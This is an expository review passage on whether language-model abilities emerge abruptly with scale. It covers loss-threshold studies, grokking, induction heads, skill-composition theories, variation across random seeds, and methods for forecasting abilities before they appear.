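Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided the most systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size because a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta had beaten the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets in English and Chinese.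 Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start of the curve. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to guessing on the same four datasets. The format of the questions doesn't seem to be the reason, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. The researchers suspected that the four datasets were harder.

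Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argued that this early improvement did not reflect knowledge. A model that always answers A with complete certainty has a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each of the four options 25% has a score of 0.75, even though neither uses the question. A model can therefore halve its error just by becoming less confident, and only a score below 0.75 shows that its answers reflect any knowledge.

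Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks from the 2023 paper and concluded that only the largest model had beaten the guessing baseline. They had to assume how the original graphs were normalised, so this reanalysis is suggestive at best. They made a stronger, more general point in reply to another team, which had found that the loss on correct options fell smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues noted that the loss on wrong options was falling too, and that the two losses diverged only late in training. A model may first learn what answers to such questions look like and only later which one is right, so smooth improvement at the first is not evidence that its ability to pick the right answer improves smoothly.

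Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, so the explanation of Schaeffer and colleagues could still account for two of the four cases. Scores also climbed gradually once the loss had passed 2.2, so the curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping. The loss value depends on the training text and how software splits it into tokens, so other developers cannot use 2.2 as a warning level. Even within one project, researchers learn where a threshold lies only after a model has crossed it.

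### Whether the ability is learning from the prompt

A different challenge concerned what the tests measured. Berti and colleagues report that in 2023 Lu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of prompting and training. They tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words.

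Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning, a general ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their view, instruction tuning, or further training to follow written instructions, improved performance but did not create a real ability to reason. If they were right, most of the listed emergent abilities would be signs of a single one. New abilities could still surprise developers, who would need to know when a model could use its examples well enough to do a given task.

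Berti and colleagues point out that later models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 do far better on demanding problems, which casts doubt on how far the 2023 conclusion about reasoning still applies. Both are reasoning models, a type the 2023 experiment did not include.

### The position at the end of 2024

By then Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is not enough to establish a sudden change in a model. Anyone claiming such a change would also need to use a continuous metric, a large enough test set and models of intermediate size. Schaeffer's case was strongest for long answers such as sums, where the mechanism is simple and rescoring the outputs supported it.

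The way abilities are scored does not account for everything. Du and colleagues found two exam benchmarks on which a threshold remained even under continuous metrics, and Schaeffer's own team found in 2024 that such metrics do not make multiple-choice scores predictable. The debate therefore weakened the claim that abilities appear sharply more than the claim that they are hard to predict. Neither side had used a continuous metric to predict a jump before observing it, though other researchers had begun to try.

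Evidence from later studies is mixed. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of 1,186 publicly listed models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, pooling so many models with different training could blur jumps that occur at different sizes. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Beyond a certain size, the models abruptly began to learn the biographies, and the change was visible in the loss itself. More recent work found that training runs differing only in their random seed can split into successes and failures, even under a continuous metric. A textbook from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

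## What changes inside a model when it acquires an ability

The evidence in the dispute about scoring came mostly from finished models, usually one at each size. Their scores can't show whether a model learned a skill gradually or all at once. Other researchers therefore followed networks through training, looked for the internal parts that changed, and eventually repeated the same training run many times. They found that some changes are abrupt even when measured with continuous metrics, although most of the evidence comes from small models.

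### Grokking

In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Grokking* a network that seemed only to have memorised its training examples and then, long afterwards, learned the rule behind them. The network was a small transformer, the same type as GPT-3, with about 400,000 parameters, and they trained it to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers start again at 0 after 96, much as hours start again after 12. In this system 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

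The team trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 training steps (each step adjusts the parameters once), it got almost all the training equations right. It made very little progress on the unseen equations until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking.

A softer score would not have shown steady progress in this case. The loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall, so the network would have seemed to be getting worse. After training on modular addition, some networks' internal representations of the numbers formed a circle, which suggests that these networks had learned the structure of the problem.

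The delay depended heavily on the training set-up. Scores on seen and unseen equations rose together when there were plenty of training equations, but the delay grew quickly as the number fell. When the network saw about 25% to 30% of a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one more percentage point lengthened the typical time to success on unseen entries by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other adjustments. Later in 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and removed it from arithmetic tables. They traced grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters.

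Grokking shows that a network can learn a general rule quickly, late in training, but it is a poor model of how large language models are trained. It requires many passes over a small set of examples, while developers usually show a large model each text only once or a few times. This makes a long gap between memorising and generalising unlikely.

### Induction heads

The best-studied abrupt change in language models involves in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced the change to a particular pair of attention heads. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. For each token, an attention head weights the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the largest weights.

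Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has already attached to each token some information about the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that mark to find "Dursley" and makes it more probable as the next word. The same procedure works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. After these heads formed, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

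Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a window that covers only 1% to 2% of a large model's training, it rose to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The change was big enough to produce a visible bump in the overall loss curve, unlike the arrival of a skill such as arithmetic.

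The researchers studied 34 models and had several kinds of evidence that the heads caused the improvement:

- Induction heads formed in the same window as the improvement. Models with only one layer, which cannot contain the necessary pair, developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.
- The team changed the design so that a single head could combine information about a token with information about the one before it. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.
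- When the team removed induction heads from small finished models, in-context learning fell sharply. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of it disappeared.

The case is much weaker for large models, because the team did not remove heads from its largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of their training. Some other change, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. The steady value of 0.4 could also hide later changes, because the loss on the 50th token kept falling and further gains over it were probably harder to make.

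This jump is visible in the loss itself, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. But it occurs during training, whereas the 2022 claims were about model size. Models of many sizes reached about the same 0.4 at about the same point in training. Much smaller models also have induction heads, so these heads alone can't explain why only the larger versions of GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers from examples in a prompt.

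### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

A model can learn single skills abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps. It supposes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a piece or not. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

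Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that the share of tokens that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails on tokens that need the others. Adding up the shares of those tokens shows that the avoidable part of the loss is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This is a power law, like the scaling laws researchers observe. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, this part of the loss follows the same power law in model size.

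The table illustrates this with α = 1, assuming that learning a skill cuts the penalty on its tokens from 5 to 1.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.61% | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.002 |

When the model learns the 100th skill, the penalty on the relevant tokens immediately drops from 5 to 1. The average loss drops by only 0.0002, because six tokens in 100,000 need that skill. Loss falls much more slowly in real models than in the table. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia, a series of openly available language models. At that rate, learning ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the remaining avoidable loss.

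They first tested the idea by training a small network on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to compute whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others. The total loss fell as a power law, while the network learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. Such jumps can therefore produce a scaling law, at least when the data is designed to have this effect.

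Evidence from language was less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggested that most tokens depend on several skills. The same reasoning could explain BIG-bench's "breakthroughness". Performance on a task would jump if the task depended on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same size, and would improve steadily if models learned the skills at different sizes.

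This makes the theory hard to refute, since a suitable number of hidden skills can account for almost any curve. The team acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. It also tried to identify the skills by grouping tokens that affected a model's parameters in similar ways, and some of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off roughly as the theory predicts, but the measurement was very imprecise.

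*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derived a distribution of subtasks similar to the 2023 theory's from more basic assumptions, but in its model a network learns many subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the 2023 theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Michaud and colleagues pointed out that the sharp drops on single tokens might be due to chance, which they could not check with only one training run at each size.

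### Why combinations of skills come later

Many tasks need several skills at once. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of politics to work out who "they" are. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) calculated how competence at such combinations should grow with scale. They assumed that each passage of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes about a passage closely follow the avoidable part of its loss on that passage.

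Suppose that a model makes serious mistakes on 10% of passages, and that making it ten times larger halves this to 5%. If the passages are grouped into pairs, and a pair counts as failed when the model makes a serious mistake on either passage, the larger model fails on at most 10% of pairs. That is the smaller model's failure rate on single passages. Each pair of passages uses twice as many skills as a single passage, and these skills can also be grouped into pairs. The calculation therefore guarantees that the larger model has at least the same competence at pairs of skills as it guaranteed for the smaller model at single skills. Making the model ten times larger again gives the same guarantee for sets of four skills.

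Models could not learn every combination of four skills from examples. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10^14 sets of four, roughly 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data. A model that handles a good share of them must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training.

The theory explains why combinations of skills may come later, but not why they should come suddenly. It gives only minimum levels of competence, so actual models may reach a given level sooner. Arora and Goyal preferred the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually. They assumed the scaling law and did not analyse how training produces a skill.

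The p^L argument can explain a steep rise in ability if L counts skills instead of tokens. If a task needs four independent skills, raising the success rate on each from 50% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from about 6% to 81%. Unlike four tokens, four skills may all be needed for a one-word answer, so a tester may have no partly correct output to reward. However, if the probability the model gives the right answer were also the product of the four success rates, its logarithm, and therefore the loss, would still change steadily.

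In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on some combinations of shape, colour and size, then asked for combinations that were missing from the training images, such as a small blue triangle. The ability to produce these appeared suddenly, after the generators had learned the separate properties. The rise was steep partly because the team scored the images by multiplying the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were each right. That score is reasonable for a picture that has to get all three right, but a steep rise in it does not show a sudden change inside the network.

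*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) tracked nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of training. It tested them on 53 simple tasks and 38 made by chaining simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". The models usually reached a fixed accuracy level on a combined task after reaching it on the component tasks. The order in which they reached that level on the different tasks was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order). If the order is reliable, component skills could serve as early warnings of more complex ones.

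Liu and colleagues measured the order in which models acquire abilities, not how suddenly they acquire them, and scored every task by exact match. Models tend to reach a fixed score later on harder tasks, even if they improve smoothly on all of them. The consistent order disappeared when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

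A network can also fail at a combination after learning all its parts. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses this in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In these networks, a single fact that links two bodies of knowledge can suddenly make many new inferences possible. This result does not establish whether the same happens in language models.

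### Repeating the same training run

Almost every graph in the dispute shows one training run per model size. Two runs of the same size can differ in their random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) examines how much the seed matters.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using about 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs learning a method that worked on longer numbers, others failing, and few falling in between. On a similar counting task with 250 seeds per size, performance jumped dramatically as size increased for one choice of seed and improved steadily for another, although the training data and settings were the same.

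As the addition models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that every run scores either 5% or 90%, and that the chance of scoring 90% rises by the same amount each time the model doubles in size. The average score then rises steadily, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% once more than half of the runs succeed.

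| Relative size | Chance of success | Score of one run | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 70% | 90% | 64.5% |
| 16 | 90% | 90% | 81.5% |

The third column shows one possible result of training a single model at each size. It looks like an ability that emerges at size 8, although the average rises by the same 17 points there as at every other step. With these chances, a series of single runs would show one clean jump about 57% of the time, but the jump could come at any of the four steps. About 41% of the time, the score would fall at least once as the models grew.

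Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. The runs still formed two clusters. This is stronger evidence of a real difference between models than a jump in accuracy, because the runs used the same model size, data and metric.

One change was abrupt even across the whole set of runs. No addition model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, learned to handle the longer numbers. As soon as models had that minimum capacity, some runs succeeded, forming a cluster separate from the failures. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

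Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so for MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, the team started with an existing language model, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It made 80 copies, replaced the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output stage with random numbers, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

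When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. When they made up 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25%, the level of guessing. Above a 20% share, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already did so consistently at a 10% share. For the smaller model at that share, the loss also formed more than one cluster. In a statistical test, the probability of such a pattern was less than 0.1% if there were really only one cluster.

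These results provide little evidence about how models acquire exam knowledge. A copy scores near zero when it fails to give valid answers such as "B", and about 25% when it gives valid answers at random. The clusters therefore mainly separate copies that had relearned the answer format from those that had not. All 80 copies also shared the rest of a trained network, so they may have varied less than 80 models trained from scratch would have.

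A grammar experiment came closer to testing a general rule. Researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary. For the new sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second, correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Models with three layers typically scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent, with most of the 80 runs scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

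### Attention patterns that appear abruptly

Zhao and colleagues compared runs mainly at the end of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied when an ability appears during training and what changes inside the model at that moment. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and saved copies from throughout training.

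In one task, the model had to repeat a sequence by predicting 9 after seeing the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Other tasks were to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people in a sentence had received something. Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the sequence, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

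Abrupt learning during training can produce jumps across model sizes. The Pythia models, for example, train for 143,000 steps. If a small model would need 200,000 steps to learn a skill and a larger one needs 60,000, only the larger one will have it when training stops. A graph of final scores would then show the ability as absent at one size and present at the next.

For each task, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Copies were usually saved every 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, so the rise was quick relative to the whole of training but may not have been instantaneous. Attention patterns changed at the same time. In the repetition task, heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the previous token or on the token to copy, much like the pair of heads that Olsson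 and colleagues had described.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last saved copy that lacked the ability with the first that had it. They ran both on the same prompt, replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier copy with those from the later copy, and left everything else unchanged. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. After testing every head this way, they replaced the weights of up to 16 of the most helpful heads together. This recovered most of the difference between the two copies, while replacing a single head's weights recovered much less. The earlier copy evidently had most of the other components it needed, but couldn't attend to the right parts of the prompt.

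The team used the same prompt to choose the most helpful heads and to measure their effect, which could exaggerate the effect. It worked with single prompts because a model learned different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the curve for any one of them. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of helpful heads for different repetition prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would, but they were far from identical.

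Artificial tasks gave some idea of why the patterns are hard to learn. In one, a small transformer had to combine eight particular bits out of 16, and it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Longer inputs lengthened the period without progress. Adding attention heads helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern, which might explain why larger models tend to learn sooner. Unlike grokking, this kind of abrupt learning shows up in the training loss.

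### How far this reconciles the two camps

If the results hold for larger models, each side was partly right. A model can acquire an ability abruptly, and the difference between models that have it and models that lack it remains under a continuous metric. But the chance of acquiring it can grow gradually with size, so a jump between two published models need not mark the size at which the ability becomes possible. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for gradual change beneath the jumps in the probability a model gives each correct token, while Zhao and colleagues found it in the proportion of training runs that succeed. These two kinds of gradual change could occur in different tasks, or even in the same one.

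The reconciliation is incomplete because the minimum capacity that Zhao and colleagues found is a real threshold in size. The reconciliation also offers little immediate help with prediction. A developer would need roughly 100 runs at the same size to estimate a chance of success near 50% to within about ten percentage points, and a company that trains one very large model has only one run. Even if the company knew the chance was 70%, it would not know whether its own model would have the ability.

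The evidence also comes from small models and narrow tasks. The experiments that trained models from scratch covered addition, counting and one rule of grammar. The MMLU experiment retrained existing models and mostly tested the answer format. The Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters and completed short patterns. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, for example, came from one published run at each size, so it could reflect a lucky seed, a real threshold or steady progress that the scoring didn't capture.

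## Attempts to predict abilities before they appear

If abilities grow predictably with scale, researchers should be able to forecast a larger model's abilities before training it. Forecasting is a stricter test than explaining results afterward, because the forecaster has to commit to a number before seeing the result. Attempts since 2023 have gone fairly well for abilities that smaller models already show occasionally, but much less well for those at which every existing model fails.

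### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own codebase very accurately. It took the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted them with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes.

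The company also forecast the larger model's ability to write short Python programs for the HumanEval benchmark, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, fell roughly as a power of compute. The table illustrates this for one problem, assuming that this value halves with each tenfold increase in compute.

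| Relative compute | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 56% |

The middle column falls by the same factor at every step, even though the pass rate seems to rise suddenly from almost nothing. Anyone who could measure the first two pass rates could therefore predict the other three.

But very low pass rates are hard to measure. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts for GPT-4 before training ended. The published graph shows that GPT-4's result on the third-easiest group closely matched the forecast. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI kept the model's size, compute and training method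 secret.

The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. If a bet had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, the right answer is no even if the gambler won, because such a bet loses $85 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the solved examples in the prompt include only good bets that paid off and bad bets that didn't. A model can fit all of them by looking only at the result. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

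### Measuring very rare successes

OpenAI's method works only if small models sometimes succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for such successes by having a model attempt each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2 in 40,000, or 0.005%.

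Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest.

| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Understanding dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

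The first forecast was almost exact, probably partly by luck, since the last one was 19% too high. The team fitted a separate curve to each problem because some problems became easier much faster than others. A single curve for the whole test gave a forecast of 6.55% in the first row. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute.

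Other tasks did not follow the power law. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model has to follow unusual patterns in its prompt. On five of them, success rates rose at an increasing pace as models grew, so a curve fitted to small models would underestimate how well larger ones do. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few points to judge. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition accelerate in the same way as those on the five tasks.

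Hu and colleagues proved that if success at each step of a task follows the power law, performance on the whole task improves quickly at first, through gains on the easy steps, and then slows because of the hardest one. This is the opposite of a jump, although jumps are commonly explained by tasks needing several steps. They suggested instead that a model contains several methods for the same task, and that a method that works badly in small models takes over in large ones. A formula based on this idea fitted the curves better, but it had more adjustable numbers and the team fitted it after seeing the results, so it has not yet predicted a jump.

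### Forecasting one ability from others

Most model families come in only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto therefore pooled 77 publicly available models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They needed a better common scale than compute, because some families get much more ability out of the same compute than others.

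They built one from the models' scores on eight common benchmarks, using principal component analysis to find the combinations of scores on which the models differed most. The first combination, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within a model family, the first combination rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. To predict scores on another task from the three combinations, they fitted an S-shaped curve to weaker models and checked it on stronger ones.

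Four of the test tasks came from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Scores on all four followed smooth curves. Results from models that did only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where the steep part of the curve would come, while forecasts from compute alone were much worse. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents from weaker models' scores. The formulas Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024 also gave accurate predictions for later models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

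This is good evidence that some of the 2022 jumps were steep curves measured at too few points. But the method has serious limits for forecasting. It requires the new model's scores on other benchmarks, which a developer who has not trained the model yet would also have to forecast. It also requires some models that have already begun to succeed at the task.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

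Repeated sampling doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among three options is right a third of the time, and these lucky guesses hide any small improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. In the following invented example, A is the right answer out of three options. The probabilities don't add up to 1 because the model could also write something else.

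| Model | A (right) | B | C | A's share of the three | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 44% | Right |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 50% | Right |

The probability of the right answer, A, rises steadily with model size, and a forecaster could easily extrapolate it. The mark still goes from right to wrong and back, because the medium model gives B a higher probability than A. A's share of the three options' total probability also falls before it rises, even though this share is a continuous metric.

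On real benchmarks, models that gave the right option the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave to wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They did not test whether such forecasts would work, but there is some hope that they might, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together on several benchmarks.

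### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the hardest case, in which every available model is still guessing. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They turned this into a forecast in four steps:

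1. Fine-tune saved copies of a small model, taken from different points in its pretraining, on various amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data D, find the pretraining loss E at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples that a prompt contains. This gives the loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should begin to succeed.

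The team based its forecasts on copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores began to rise. The team then removed the most advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
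| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Four times the compute is enough to double both the parameters and the training text, so the warning is useful but short. A tolerance of 0.1 in loss is also fairly wide. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues equated a fall in loss of 0.15 with growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Many of their errors were well below 0.1, but an error near that limit could put the predicted model size off by a factor of two or three.

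The LLaMA 2 forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all three models scored below 0.2%. The forecast was that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model.

The four benchmarks were also ones on which larger models were known to succeed, so the team had to predict when the ability would appear, but not whether it would. They warned that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Dangerous abilities add another difficulty, because a developer would need training examples of them and would be creating a model that is better at them.

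### How regular the trends are

When smaller models already do better than chance on a task, researchers can forecast a larger model's accuracy from its predicted loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) first predicted the loss on a task's correct answers from model size and training data, then converted that loss into accuracy. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the average error was about four percentage points, compared with over 30 when the paper predicted accuracy directly. Its MMLU forecast was off by less than two points, so the problem with wrong options doesn't always make the forecast of a benchmark average inaccurate.

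The 2025 re-examination by Lourie and colleagues was less encouraging. It found regular improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, and it showed how much a forecast depends on the forecaster's choices, such as which text is used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one laboratory's models but followed a clean curve in those of another laboratory, which had offered a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ seemed to show no trend in one set of models only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

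*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025) reported a simple formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from compute. This result is compatible with the findings of Lourie and colleagues if conditions matter as much as they suggest. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes such formulas as working under controlled conditions, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that they can fit when models are above chance on the task. Neither condition holds for a new ability in a model with a new training method.

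### Learning the shape of the curve

All of these methods assume a formula for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Michael Hu and colleagues instead trained a small neural network on the score histories of 144 language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network forecast the scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the model's true future loss.

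The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores, and they contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 77% of the time, against 64% for the formula. It worked on a few models much larger than those it was trained on, up to 12 billion parameters, and on tasks that were not in its training data. Most of the improvement came from using past scores and a flexible curve, and only about a tenth came from the probabilities of individual tokens.

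However, a low average error is weak evidence that the network can predict jumps. If a score stays at chance for most of a run, a forecast of no change will be nearly perfect until the ability appears. The study also covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers. The network can only make forecasts for a run that has already started, so it is most useful for deciding which of several runs to continue.

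### Warning signs inside a model

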